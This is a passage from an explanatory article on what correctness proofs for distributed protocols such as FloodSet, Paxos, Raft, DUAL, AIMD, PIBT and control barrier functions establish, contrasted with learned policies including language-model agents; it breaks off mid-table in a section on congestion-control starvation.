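# What is lost when learned policies replace provably correct distributed protocols

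## Distributed protocols, learned policies, and what safety and liveness mean

A distributed system consists of computers, routers, robots or programs that each run their own code and coordinate by exchanging messages. The rules for this coordination are called a distributed protocol. Databases, payment systems and cloud storage depend on such protocols to keep many machines consistent while some of them fail. Because messages can arrive late and components can break at any moment, a few trial runs reveal little about how the system will behave. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have therefore written mathematical proofs that particular protocols never do certain forbidden things and that they eventually finish their work. More recently, engineers have begun using learned policies for some of this coordination. These are functions whose parameters come from training on data or reward,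 and they include prompted language models. Learned policies often perform better on average, but they rarely come with a proof.

### Three servers and one crash

*Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (Hui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that contains most of the difficulty. Three servers, P1, P2 and P3, must agree on a single value, 0 or 1. The value might stand for whether to install a database transaction or discard it, the example used in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985). Either choice is acceptable as long as every server makes the same one. P1 and P2 propose 0, P3 proposes 1, and each sends its proposal to the others. P3 crashes halfway through sending, so its proposal reaches P1 but not P2. P1 now has 0, 0 and 1, while P2 has 0, 0 and nothing from P3.

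Suppose each server picks the largest value it receives. P1 picks 1 and P2 picks 0, so they disagree. Majority voting works in this case, but it fails if P1 proposes 0, P2 proposes 1, and P3 crashes in the same way as before. P2 then has one vote for each value and needs a tie-break. If ties go to 0, the servers disagree whenever P3 had proposed 1, because P1 counts two votes for 1. If ties go to 1, they disagree whenever P3 had proposed 0. P2 did not receive P3's value, so it cannot tell which tie-break is right. An algorithm called FloodSet solves this correctly with more rounds of messages, but any solution has to work for every way in which P3 might crash.

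A *process* is one participant in a distributed system. The lecture notes *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) model it as a state plus a transition function, which takes only the current state and the incoming messages and returns a new state and the messages to send, so a process cannot read another's state or tell whether its own messages have arrived. The transition functions together are the *protocol*. A *configuration* is a snapshot of every process's state and every undelivered message, and an *execution* is a sequence of configurations in which each follows from the last by one event, such as the delivery of a message.

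In a second execution, P3 crashes slightly later than in the one above, after its message has also reached P2. P1 has received the same messages in both executions, so its next action must be the same in both, whatever its program. Aspnes's notes trace the field's impossibility results to this kind of incomplete information.

### Timing, failures and the adversary

What P2 can conclude from the gap depends on timing. In a *synchronous* system, all processes move in rounds and a message sent in one round arrives by the end of it, so P2 can infer from a missing message that P3 has crashed. In an *asynchronous* system, messages arrive eventually, but there is no bound on how long they take or on how slowly a process may run. Fischer and colleagues also rule out synchronised clocks, so processes cannot use time-outs and cannot tell a crashed peer from a slow one. Real networks lie between these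 two models. *Partial synchrony* covers part of that range. In it, either a bound on delay exists but the processes do not know it, or a known bound takes effect only after some initial period.

A *failure model* specifies what may go wrong. In a *crash failure*, a process stops permanently, possibly after sending only some of its messages. A *Byzantine* process may do anything. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger, with traitors among them. A traitor can send "attack" to one general and "retreat" to another. A server with corrupted memory or under an intruder's control can send conflicting messages in the same way. The model also limits how many processes may fail. A protocol's *fault threshold* is the largest number of failed processes under which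 its guarantees still hold.

Theorists model failures as the choices of an imaginary *adversary*. *Improved Communication Complexity of Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2022) describes an adversary for crashes that knows the algorithm, has unlimited computing power, and decides which processes crash, when, and which of their last messages get through. The adversary is a way of writing "for every possible pattern of failures and delays", not an opponent anyone expects to meet. The theory also lets Byzantine processes collude, because a guarantee that covers every behaviour must cover coordinated behaviour too.

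Protocols that flip coins need a more careful definition. Aspnes (2018), in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, treats the adversary as a function that maps the execution so far to the next step. A strong adversary has access to every past coin flip and every process's internal state, but not to future flips. Aspnes grants that nature is probably not so malicious, so researchers have designed faster protocols for weaker adversaries, such as ones that cannot read message contents. In every case, the guarantee holds only for executions that the chosen timing model, failure model and adversary allow.

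### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one might want to prove into *safety properties*, which state that something will not happen, and *liveness properties*, which state that something must happen. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, traces both to Robert Floyd, who showed in 1967 how to prove that an ordinary program cannot stop with a wrong answer and that it does stop. Few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so both notions needed generalising.

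In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally define liveness alongside safety. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that halts repeats its last state forever) and a property as the set of executions it permits. The notation σᵢ means the first i states of an execution σ.

- P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, there is some i such that every continuation of σᵢ also lies outside P.
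- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that lies in P.

A finite log can show that a safety property has been violated, but not that a liveness property has. If P1 has decided 1 and P2 has decided 0, the log up to that moment is a counterexample to "no two servers decide differently", and nothing that happens later can change that. If P2 has not decided after a million rounds, it might still decide in the next one, so no finite log, however long, can show that it never will. Aspnes's notes give the example of a mail system that eventually either delivers or returns every message, where a sender could wait decades without being able to show a violation.

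Engineers usually want a deadline, not just a guarantee that something eventually happens. "P2 decides within ten rounds" is a safety property, because reaching the end of round ten without a decision is an identifiable bad event. Alpern and Schneider also count freedom from deadlock as a safety property. A test can therefore catch a deadlock or a missed deadline in principle, but only if it runs an execution in which one occurs. Lamport argued that exhaustive testing is impossible because there are too many possible execution sequences, and that a multiprocess program without a proof would probably contain subtle errors that would cause occasional mysterious failures.

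Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let Q be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every execution except those that are in Q but outside P. Then L is a liveness property, and the intersection of Q and L is exactly P. Any requirement on a single execution can therefore be expressed as a safety property combined with a liveness property. An average over many executions, such as mean throughput, is neither kind of property, because no single execution has it or lacks it.

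For the three servers, the task goes by the name of *consensus*, and a correct protocol has to meet three conditions:

- Agreement: all processes that decide choose the same value.
- Validity: the value they choose is some process's input.
- Termination: every non-faulty process eventually decides.

Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. Dropping any one of them makes the problem trivial. For example, servers that never decide satisfy agreement and validity, and servers that always output 0 satisfy agreement and termination.

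Definitions of consensus vary in ways that can matter. Aspnes's notes require agreement only among the non-faulty processes. Under that definition, a server could decide 1, report it to a customer, and crash, and the others could then decide 0. The notes also use a different validity condition, which says that if all processes start with the same input, the non-faulty ones must decide on it. That version suits Byzantine failures, where it is unclear what counts as the input of a process that lies.

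Randomisation affects safety and liveness differently, as Aspnes points out. Any violation of agreement happens after finitely many steps, and so after finitely many coin flips, which means its probability is above zero. Requiring agreement with probability 1 is therefore the same as requiring it in every execution. Termination can have probability 1 even if some executions never end, because those executions can have a combined probability of zero. Designers of randomised protocols generally settle for termination with probability 1.

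### How training produces a policy

A learned policy can replace a hand-written transition function. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Congestion control determines how fast a computer sends data over links it shares with other senders. The computer typically has no direct information about those senders or the link's capacity. It receives only acknowledgements for packets that arrived, and a congestion control protocol maps the history of that feedback to the next sending rate. People wrote this map by hand for TCP, the Internet's prevalent protocol. Jay and colleagues instead train a policy, which they call Aurora, to choose the rate.

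Aurora divides time into short intervals. After each one the sender computes how fast latency is changing, how the interval's mean latency compares with the lowest mean so far, and how many packets it sent for each one acknowledged. The last few sets of these numbers form the *observation*. A small neural network turns the observation into an *action*, a number a that changes the rate. If a is positive, the new rate is the old one multiplied by 1 + 0.025a. If a is negative, the new rate is the old one divided by 1 − 0.025a. The simulator then returns a *reward*:

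10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

Throughput is in packets per second, latency is in seconds, and loss is the share of packets that go unacknowledged. One extra percentage point of loss subtracts 20 points, and sending two more packets per second through adds them back. The formula weighs the three quantities against each other without setting a hard limit on any of them.

Training aims to maximize the *expected return*, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], which is the sum of the rewards rₜ over time, averaged over everything random, with later rewards given less weight by a discount factor γ below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred intervals away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. That is enough weight for training to account for the later losses caused when sending too fast fills a buffer. Software repeatedly runs the current policy in a simulator, records the results, and adjusts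 the network's parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely.

Several policies can also learn together. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent chooses an action based on its own past actions and observations, then receives a new observation, and the team receives one shared reward. A *joint policy* is a set of local policies, one per agent. If the local policies are random, the probability of a joint action is the product of the local probabilities, π(**a**|**h**) = ∏ πᵢ(aᵢ|hᵢ), where hᵢ is agent i's history of actions and observations. Each agent is a process in the earlier sense, since it uses only local information and its actions can include sending messages.

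In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the objective is again an expected discounted sum, now of the shared reward. Training gets harder, though, because what each agent must learn keeps changing. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that every agent influences the others' learning as well as the environment. One common remedy is centralized training for decentralized execution, the subject of *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024). During training, a second network called a critic estimates the expected return and may use information from all the agents at once. Developers then discard the critic and deploy only the local policies.

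The three servers could learn this way, with a team reward of 1 when the survivors decide on the same valid value and 0 otherwise. The undiscounted expected return is then the probability of success under the crashes the simulator draws, so a probability distribution has replaced the adversary. Hui and colleagues observe that a policy that wins in expectation is weaker than a protocol that never loses.

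A prompted language model also fits the definition of a learned policy, if a little awkwardly. Its observation is the text in its context window, the text it can process at once, which holds the instructions, the messages from other agents and the results of earlier steps. Its output is a probability distribution over possible next pieces of text, from which software draws a message or a command. In the notation above this is πᵢ(aᵢ|hᵢ), with the history written out in words. The fit is awkward because the expected return of a team of such models on its job typically played no part in their training. Aurora's network acquired its parameters by practising the task it performs. A language model's developer trained it on a vast body of general text and then on many other tasks, and whoever assembles the team usually changes only the prompts.

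### Where learned policies take over, and why

In computer networks, the motive for using learned policies is better average performance. CUBIC, the version of TCP that Linux uses by default, cuts its sending rate after any packet loss. But packets can also be lost without congestion, for example when a phone moves between base stations, and slowing down then wastes capacity. Jay and colleagues argue that a policy can distinguish the two cases from the history of acknowledgements, because congestion loss rises with the sending rate and random loss doesn't depend on it. A similar argument can be made for routing, the choice of paths through a network, because traffic has patterns that a fixed rule doesn't use.

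Robots that share a warehouse floor or airspace also have hand-designed rules, some with proofs that the robots will not collide. These proofs tend to rely on simplified models of motion and sensing, and rules that stay within those models can make robots slow or overly cautious in a crowd. Developers train policies mainly to get robots to their goals faster, but also for tasks that may have no existing protocol, such as coordinating directly from camera images.

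Teams of language-model agents often have no provably correct protocol to replace. When agents divide up a programming job or debate a plan in ordinary English, they have to agree on things that nobody has specified formally, and without a specification there is no validity condition to prove. Sometimes they only need to agree on a single value, and protocols for that have existed for decades. Developers may still let the agents settle it by discussion, because the agents already exchange messages in prose and a discussion takes no extra engineering.

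## What the proofs of hand-designed protocols establish

Many correctness proofs for distributed protocols are short enough to give almost in full, and their steps show where each assumption is used and what goes wrong without it.

### FloodSet and the failure-free round

FloodSet, the algorithm that solves the three-server problem, has every server repeat everything it has heard. Each server keeps a set W, which at first contains only its own proposal. The algorithm runs for f + 1 rounds, where f is the largest number of crashes the servers must tolerate. In each round, each server sends its W to all the others and adds whatever it receives to its own W. After the last round, each server decides on the smallest value in its W.

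The proof, as Hui and colleagues present it, relies on a round in which no server crashes. There must be at least one, because at most f servers crash and there are f + 1 rounds. In that round, all the surviving servers receive the same messages and end up with the same W. After that, no server has anything new to send, so the sets and their minimums stay equal. Validity holds because W only contains proposals, and termination holds because the number of rounds is fixed.

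With three servers and one crash, FloodSet takes two rounds. Suppose P1 and P2 propose 1, P3 proposes 0, and P3 crashes after reaching only P1. After the first round, P1 has {0, 1} and P2 has {1}, so if they stopped then, P1 would decide 0 and P2 would decide 1. In the second round, P1 passes on the 0, so both servers have {0, 1} and decide 0. In the original example, where P1 and P2 propose 0 and P3 proposes 1, both servers also have {0, 1} after the same two rounds.

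Two rounds are not enough to tolerate two crashes. Suppose there are four servers, where P4 proposes 0 and the rest propose 1. P4 crashes in round one after reaching only P3, and P3 crashes in round two after reaching only P2. P2 then has {0, 1} and P1 has {1}. In a third round, which would have no crash, P2 would tell P1 about the 0.

The argument holds only if rounds are synchronous, at most f servers fail, and they fail only by crashing. If messages can arrive after their round has ended, a round without crashes no longer guarantees that the sets are equal. If a server can lie, it can send a 0 to a single peer in the last round, when there is no time left to pass it on.

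### Majorities that overlap

Paxos (Leslie Lamport, 1998) and Raft (Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout, 2014) guarantee agreement without any assumption about timing. Both rely on *quorums*, groups of servers large enough to act for the whole system, and here any majority is a quorum. The sizes of any two majorities of n servers add up to more than n, so the two must share at least one server.

Paxos uses the shared server to carry information from one attempt at agreement to the next:

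1. A proposer picks a ballot number that nobody else uses and sends it to the servers.
2. A server that has not already promised a higher number promises to ignore all lower ones. It also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted so far, if any.
3. Once a majority has promised, the proposer sends out a value. This must be the value of the highest-numbered proposal in the reports. If there were none, the proposer may use its own.
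4. Each server accepts the value unless it has promised a higher number in the meantime. A value is *chosen* once a majority has accepted it under the same ballot.

Suppose a majority has accepted the value v under ballot 5, and some later ballot carries a different value. Let b be the lowest-numbered ballot after 5 that does. A majority promised b, and that majority shares a server S with the majority that accepted v. S must have accepted v before it promised b, since afterwards it would have refused ballot 5. So S reported a proposal numbered 5 or higher. Every ballot from 5 up to b − 1 carries v, because b is the lowest exception. The highest-numbered report therefore contained v, and the proposer of ballot b had to propose v, which contradicts the choice of b.

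Raft applies the same overlap to elections. Each server votes once per numbered term, so no term can have two leaders. Servers also do not vote for a candidate whose log is behind their own, which ensures that a new leader has every committed entry.

The proofs assume that servers may crash but do not send false messages, and that they retain their promises and votes after a restart, which in practice means writing them to disk. Message delays of any length cannot cause disagreement, but progress requires a majority of servers to be running and in contact long enough to finish a ballot. Five servers can therefore lose two and continue. If they lose three, they stop, but they do not contradict each other. The proofs cover the protocol, not the program that implements it, and testers have found bugs even in implementations with machine-checked proofs.

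### Lying servers and the one-third bound

If servers can send false replies, one shared server is not enough, because that server might be faulty. Suppose t of the n servers are Byzantine. A server cannot safely wait for more than n − t replies, since the faulty ones may never answer. Two groups of n − t servers share at least n − 2t members, up to t of which may be faulty. The overlap is certain to contain a correct server only if n − 2t > t, which means n > 3t. Four servers can tolerate one Byzantine server, because any two groups of three share at least two servers. Three servers cannot, because two groups of two may share only the faulty one.

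This calculation applies to quorum protocols, but the bound is more general. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in 1982 that three generals cannot cope with one traitor even when messages arrive on time. Suppose a commander tells lieutenant A to attack, and lieutenant B tells A that the order was to retreat. If B is the traitor, A has to obey the loyal commander and attack. But the traitor may instead be the commander, who ordered A to attack and B to retreat. A receives the same messages in both cases, so A attacks in both. By the same reasoning, B retreats when the commander is the traitor, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things. More rounds of messages do not help, because the traitor can keep the story consistent.

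Digital signatures change this. If the commander signs each order, B cannot forge one, and the lieutenants can compare orders to detect a commander who signed two different ones. Dufay and Dzulfikar (2026), in *Predictions Can Only Help! Communication Efficient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions*, give the limits as t < n/3 in general and t < n/2 for synchronous systems with signatures. They also cite lower bounds showing that a deterministic protocol that guarantees Byzantine agreement needs a number of rounds that grows at least in proportion to the number of actual faults, and a number of transmitted bits that grows at least with the square of that number.

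### Routes that cannot loop

Each router chooses only a packet's next hop. If the routers' choices are inconsistent, the packet can loop. Suppose that every router has a number, its distance to the destination, and forwards packets only to neighbours with a strictly lower number. Loops are then impossible, because each hop takes the packet to a router with a lower number, so it can never return to one it has already visited.

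Routers do not know their neighbours' current distances, only the last ones they received. *Reinforcing Reachable Routes*, by Varadarajan and Ramakrishnan, illustrates the problem this causes with four routers in a line, A–B–C–D. Counting hops, the distances to D are 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. When D disappears, C reports to B that it has no route. At the same time, A reports that it can reach D in 3 hops, but that route went through B. B now sets its distance to 4 and forwards packets for D to A, which sends them back. A then receives B's new distance and raises its own to 5, B raises its distance to 6, and so on. RIP, an early Internet routing protocol that works this way, ends the count by treating anything above 15 hops as unreachable, which also rules out networks with longer routes.

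In 1993 J. J. Garcia-Luna-Aceves published a fix, the Diffusing Update Algorithm (DUAL), which Cisco later used in its routing protocol EIGRP. Each router stores a *feasible distance* F, the lowest distance it has had to the destination since it last reset F. Under the *feasibility condition*, a router may choose a neighbour as its next hop only if the neighbour's last reported distance is strictly below the router's F.

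Suppose router i forwards to router k. By the condition, Fᵢ is greater than the distance k last reported. F_k is the lowest distance k has had, so it cannot exceed any distance k has reported since its last reset, however old the report. Therefore Fᵢ > F_k, so the feasible distances fall at every hop, and the argument against loops applies to them even though the reports are stale.

Raising F is dangerous because neighbours may still be relying on an old, lower report. A router with no eligible neighbour therefore keeps its next hop fixed, sends its neighbours a query with its new distance, and resets F only after all of them have replied. In the example, C's query shows B that the route through C is gone. B has F = 2 and A's reported distance is 3, so B cannot switch to A and sends A a query instead. A has no other neighbour, so it replies that it has no route, and the search ends without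 any counting.

The proof of DUAL assumes positive link costs, reliable and ordered messages between neighbours, and routers that eventually notice a dead link. DUAL's feasibility condition rejects some alternative routes that would have been free of loops, and packets can be lost while a router waits for replies. DUAL solves the count-to-infinity problem without storing whole paths, although it needs extra messages, so it is a counterexample to Varadarajan and Ramakrishnan's claim that storing the whole path is the only solution.

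### Two flows sharing a link

*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks* (Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain, 1989) makes a different kind of argument, about the state a system eventually reaches under congestion control. Under *additive increase with multiplicative decrease* (AIMD), each sender raises its rate by a fixed amount per round trip and halves it when the network signals congestion.

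Say two flows share a link with a capacity of 100 units and start at rates of 10 and 70. Each raises its rate by 1 per round trip.

| Event | Flow 1 | Flow 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Link full after 10 increases | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Both halve | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Link full after 25 increases | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| Both halve | 17.5 | 32.5 | 15 |
| Link full after 25 increases | 42.5 | 57.5 | 15 |
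| Both halve | 21.25 | 28.75 | 7.5 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both rates halves the gap. After k cuts the gap is 60/2ᵏ, so the rates converge. Other combinations of increases and cuts do not make the rates converge. If the senders subtracted a fixed amount at each cut, the gap would never shrink, and if they used multiplication both to increase and to decrease their rates, the ratio between the rates would never change.

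The calculation assumes that both flows use the same rule, have the same round-trip time, and receive every congestion signal together. Real flows often violate these assumptions. *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, 2022) simulated two flows on a 6 Mbit/s link where one receiver acknowledged every packet and the other waited to acknowledge up to four at once. Delayed acknowledgements make a sender transmit in bursts, which are more likely to overflow a nearly full buffer. One flow got 2.7 times the throughput of the other under Reno, a version of TCP that uses AIMD, and 3.2 times under CUBIC, which uses a different growth curve.

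Even so, the unfairness was bounded. The faster flow eventually fills the link, loses packets and cuts its rate, which gives the slower one time to grow. Arun and colleagues used an automated prover to show that unbounded starvation cannot arise between two AIMD flows within ten round trips if the buffer can hold one round trip's worth of data at full speed. They left longer executions to future work. Equal shares therefore need Chiu and Jain's ideal conditions, but flows seem to avoid starvation under at least some departures from them.

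### Robots on a grid

Warehouse robots can coordinate on a graph of cells, with each robot moving to a neighbouring cell or waiting at each time step. Two robots must not occupy the same cell, or swap cells in one step, since robots that swap would meet in between. *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) describes PIBT, an algorithm that plans one step at a time.

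Robots choose in order of priority, and each reserves the available cell closest to its goal. If a robot that hasn't chosen yet occupies that cell, it temporarily inherits the higher priority and must choose next, and it may displace a third robot. A robot that finds nowhere to go stays put and returns "invalid", and the robot that displaced it must try its next-closest cell. In one of the paper's examples, a chain of requests pushes a robot into a dead end. The "invalid" result passes back along the chain to a robot that has another option, and the chain continues in that direction.

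Robots never collide because each one skips any cell that another robot has already reserved, as well as the current cell of the robot that displaced it. The second check is enough to prevent swaps because when another robot reserves a robot's cell, the displaced robot always chooses its next cell immediately afterwards, so it could only swap with the robot that displaced it. Both checks apply at every step on every graph.

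The proof that every robot reaches its goal also assumes that every pair of adjacent cells lies on a cycle of at least three cells. Suppose the highest-priority robot wants to move from cell u to a neighbouring cell v. Any robot on v can move along the cycle, as can the robots behind it. Even if the cycle is full, the last robot can move into u, which the highest-priority robot is leaving. The highest-priority robot can therefore always make its move, and it reaches its goal in at most diam(G) steps, where diam(G) is the length of the longest shortest path in the graph. A robot's priority rises by 1 at each step until it arrives and then drops to the bottom, so a robot that has not yet arrived then takes the highest priority. Every robot therefore reaches its goal at some point within diam(G) × |A| steps, where |A| is the number of robots.

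An open grid meets the condition, because every pair of neighbouring cells belongs to a square of four. A 10-by-10 grid has a diameter of 18, so the bound for 50 robots is 900 steps. A dead-end aisle does not meet the condition. If one robot's goal is the last cell and another robot is standing there, both can stay where they are forever. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) adds temporary priorities and rules for entering dead-end branches, which extends the guarantee to layouts where these branches connect to a main area that meets the condition.

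PIBT also does not guarantee that all robots will be at their goals at the same time. Okumura and colleagues consider this acceptable for deliveries, where a robot that arrives gets a new task. For problems where every robot must arrive and stay, *Enhancing Lifelong Multi-Agent Path-finding by Using Artificial Potential Fields* (Pertzovsky, Stern and colleagues, 2025) describes PIBT as fast but incomplete, and contrasts it with LaCAM, whose search eventually reaches every possible arrangement of the robots. PIBT's advantage is speed. On an ordinary laptop, it planned paths for 1,000 robots on a map of 43,151 cells in at most five seconds.

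The proof assumes that robots are points that all move at once and always complete their moves, so it does not cover a robot whose wheel slips. When robots occupy every position in a cycle, they can rotate only if all of them move on time.

### Barrier functions for continuous motion

Robots that move freely through space need a different method. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function h of the system's state x that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. The system moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. A *control barrier function* is a continuously differentiable h for which some increasing function α, with α(0) = 0, satisfies

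sup over allowed u of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)), for every x.

The bracket is the rate at which h changes under the command u. L_f h is the part due to the system's own motion, and L_g h · u is the part the command controls. The inequality requires that in every state some command keeps h from falling faster than α(h). This means h may fall quickly far from danger but must not fall at the boundary, where h = 0.

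If a controller always picks such a command, the system never leaves the safe set. For α(h) = γh, a standard comparison gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h never becomes negative. The general theorem also requires the slope of h to be non-zero on the boundary and the command to vary smoothly enough with the state. In practice, a program usually takes another controller's proposed command and replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality.

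Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a line and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Their positions are p₁ < p₂, and their commands u₁ and u₂ are velocities. Let h = p₂ − p₁ − 1 and α(h) = h. The rate of change of h is u₂ − u₁, so the condition becomes

u₁ − u₂ ≤ p₂ − p₁ − 1.

The closing speed in metres per second may not exceed the spare distance in metres. If each robot's own controller commands 1.5 m/s, the closing speed is 3 m/s, and the filter does not intervene until the gap shrinks to 4 metres. It then slows both robots equally, so at a gap of 2 metres each may drive at 0.5 m/s. Five seconds after the filter first intervenes, the gap is about 1.02 metres, and it never reaches 1 metre.

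This calculation assumes the robots can change speed instantly. If each can brake at only 0.5 m/s², their closing speed falls by 1 m/s every second, and stopping from 3 m/s takes 4.5 metres. They have only 3 metres to spare when the filter starts working, so they come too close. A valid h for these robots must account for their speeds and braking limits, and finding one gets harder as robots are added. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) point out that with one condition for each pair of robots, plus limits on the motors, there may be no command that satisfies them all. They train a neural network to find a suitable function instead. The theorem also assumes the true state is known, but a robot has only an estimate from its sensors. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) addresses that gap.

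If each robot's goal lies behind the other, the two robots in the example stay safe but block each other for ever. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) finds that such deadlocks occur on the boundary of the safe set, where the pull towards the goals exactly balances the constraint that prevents a collision, and adds a decentralised procedure that provably resolves them. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) had already reported deadlocks in which the robots stayed safe but did not complete their tasks. In *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025), robots detect a deadlock and start a manoeuvre to resolve it. A barrier function proves a safety property, but liveness requires an additional mechanism and a separate proof.

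### No guaranteed decision without timing

Paxos has a similar weakness, in that its servers may never decide on a value. Suppose one server collects promises for ballot 1. Before it can send out its value, a second server collects promises for ballot 2, and the servers that made those promises refuse ballot 1. The first server tries again with ballot 3, which blocks ballot 2, and so on. This can continue forever, although the servers never disagree. Raft makes this unlikely by having each server wait a random time before it stands for election.

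Fischer and colleagues proved that in an asynchronous system where even one process may crash, every deterministic consensus protocol that never violates agreement has some execution in which no process ever decides. This holds even if the network delivers every message exactly once. They call a configuration *bivalent* if both decisions are still possible from it, and show that an adversary can keep the system bivalent forever.

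The proof begins by finding a bivalent starting point, one from which either outcome is possible. With three servers, consider the inputs 000, 100, 110 and 111. The outcome must be 0 for 000 and 1 for 111. If every starting point had only one possible outcome, two neighbours in this list would have different outcomes while differing in a single server's input. If that server is silent from the start, the others cannot distinguish the two cases, and they must decide without it because it may have crashed. They therefore reach the same decision in both cases, which contradicts the assumption.

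The next step shows that the adversary can deliver any waiting message without settling the outcome, if it chooses the right moment. If it could not, there would be some event e such that delivering the message just before e would lead to 0 and delivering it just after e would lead to 1. If the message and e concern different servers, this is impossible because their order doesn't affect the result. If they concern the same server, suppose that server stops responding just before either happens. The others must eventually decide without it. But the server may only have been slow, and when it resumes, one order of events still leads to 0 and the other to 1, which is impossible because the others have already decided.

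The adversary can now take the servers in turn, delivering each one's oldest message at a moment that keeps both outcomes possible. Every message arrives and no server crashes, yet the servers never decide. The possibility of a crash is enough to let the adversary prevent a decision, because the servers must be ready to continue without one that has gone silent.

Fischer and colleagues allowed that consensus may still be achievable in practice, and suggested more realistic assumptions about timing or weaker requirements, such as termination with probability 1. They also gave a protocol that works if a majority of processes are alive and any crashes happen before it starts. Each process waits to hear from enough others to make up a majority, and the messages they exchange then determine a single core group that every live process can identify. The obstacle is therefore a badly timed crash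 during the run. The impossibility theorem covers any deterministic transition function, whether hand-written or learned.

### Routes that never settle

The hand-designed Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) connects the separately run networks that make up the Internet, and it has no general guarantee of settling on a set of routes. Each BGP announcement lists every network on the path, so a network can reject a path that already contains it. But each operator ranks the available paths by its own policy, such as avoiding an expensive supplier, and these rankings can conflict.

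University of Washington lecture slides give an example with three networks, 1, 2 and 3, that each have a direct link to a destination 0. Each ranks the path through one neighbour above its own direct link:

- Network 1 ranks 1-2-0 above 1-0.
- Network 2 ranks 2-3-0 above 2-0.
- Network 3 ranks 3-1-0 above 3-0.

No other paths are allowed. Suppose all three start with their direct links. Network 1 switches to 1-2-0. Network 2 then switches to 2-3-0, so 1-2-0 no longer exists and network 1 returns to 1-0. That makes 3-1-0 available, and network 3 switches to it. Network 2 loses 2-3-0 and goes back to 2-0, network 1 switches to 1-2-0 again, and the cycle continues. No stable arrangement exists. If network 1 uses 1-0, then network 3 uses 3-1-0 and network 2 uses 2-0, so network 1 would switch to 1-2-0. If network 1 uses 1-2-0, then network 3 has to use 3-0, so network 2 switches to 2-3-0, which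 removes network 1's path.

*Persistent Route Oscillations in Inter-Domain Routing* (2000) first showed that such policies exist, when people widely believed that BGP always converged. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) then developed a general theory in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, showing that some sets of policies have no stable solution and that others have one that the protocol may never reach. A network can also lose its stable solution when a single link fails. Deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for large cases.

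They also found that the problem cannot occur if the policies contain no *dispute wheel*, a ring of networks in which each ranks a path through the next one at least as high as a path of its own, as in the example. Without a dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable solution and the protocol always reaches it. Policies that choose the path with the fewest networks meet this condition. But operators set their policies with little or no coordination, so nobody can check the condition for the whole Internet. Griffin and colleagues added that they did not know whether policy conflicts had caused any of the observed instability.

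### Starvation in delay-based congestion control

AIMD causes long delays because it fills network buffers until packets are lost. Newer protocols measure round-trip time instead and are designed to keep the queue short. They include BBR, which many popular websites use. Arun and colleagues proved that a large class of these protocols can *starve* a flow, meaning that one flow can get arbitrarily many times more throughput than another.

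The theorem applies to deterministic algorithms that use at least some fixed fraction φ of a link's capacity and are *delay-convergent*, meaning that when one flow runs alone on a steady link, its round-trip time ends up within a narrow band. Let δ be an upper bound on the width of that band, over all link speeds above some minimum. Round-trip times also vary for reasons unrelated to congestion, such as Wi-Fi equipment that holds acknowledgements to send them in batches. Let D be the largest such extra delay. If D > 2δ, then for any ratio s there is a scenario in which one of two flows gets at least s times the throughput of the other.

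The proof uses two very different link speeds that produce almost the same delay. In an infinite sequence of link speeds, each s/φ times the last, all the resulting delays fall within a limited range, so two of the speeds, C₁ and a much larger C₂, must have delays as close together as desired. Two flows then share a link with capacity C₁ + C₂. Because the delays are so close, the adversary can add up to D of extra delay to each flow's packets so that one flow observes exactly what it would observe alone on a link of speed C₁, and the other what it would observe alone on a link of speed C₂. A deterministic algorithm responds to the same observations in the same way, so the first flow gets at most C₁ and the second gets at least φC₂, which is at least s times as much.

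Under realistic conditions, this takes little extra delay. Vegas, an early delay-based protocol, tries to keep a few packets in the queue. If it aims for four packets of 1,500 bytes, they add 0.5 milliseconds of delay at 96 Mbit/s and 0.05 milliseconds at 960 Mbit/s. A measurement error of 0.45 milliseconds can therefore change the sending rate tenfold, and Wi-Fi can add tens of milliseconds of delay.

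Arun and colleagues then ran pairs of flows through a link emulator with a capacity of 120 Mbit/s:

| Protocol | Difference between the two flows | Slower flow (Mbit/s) | Faster flow (Mbit/s) |
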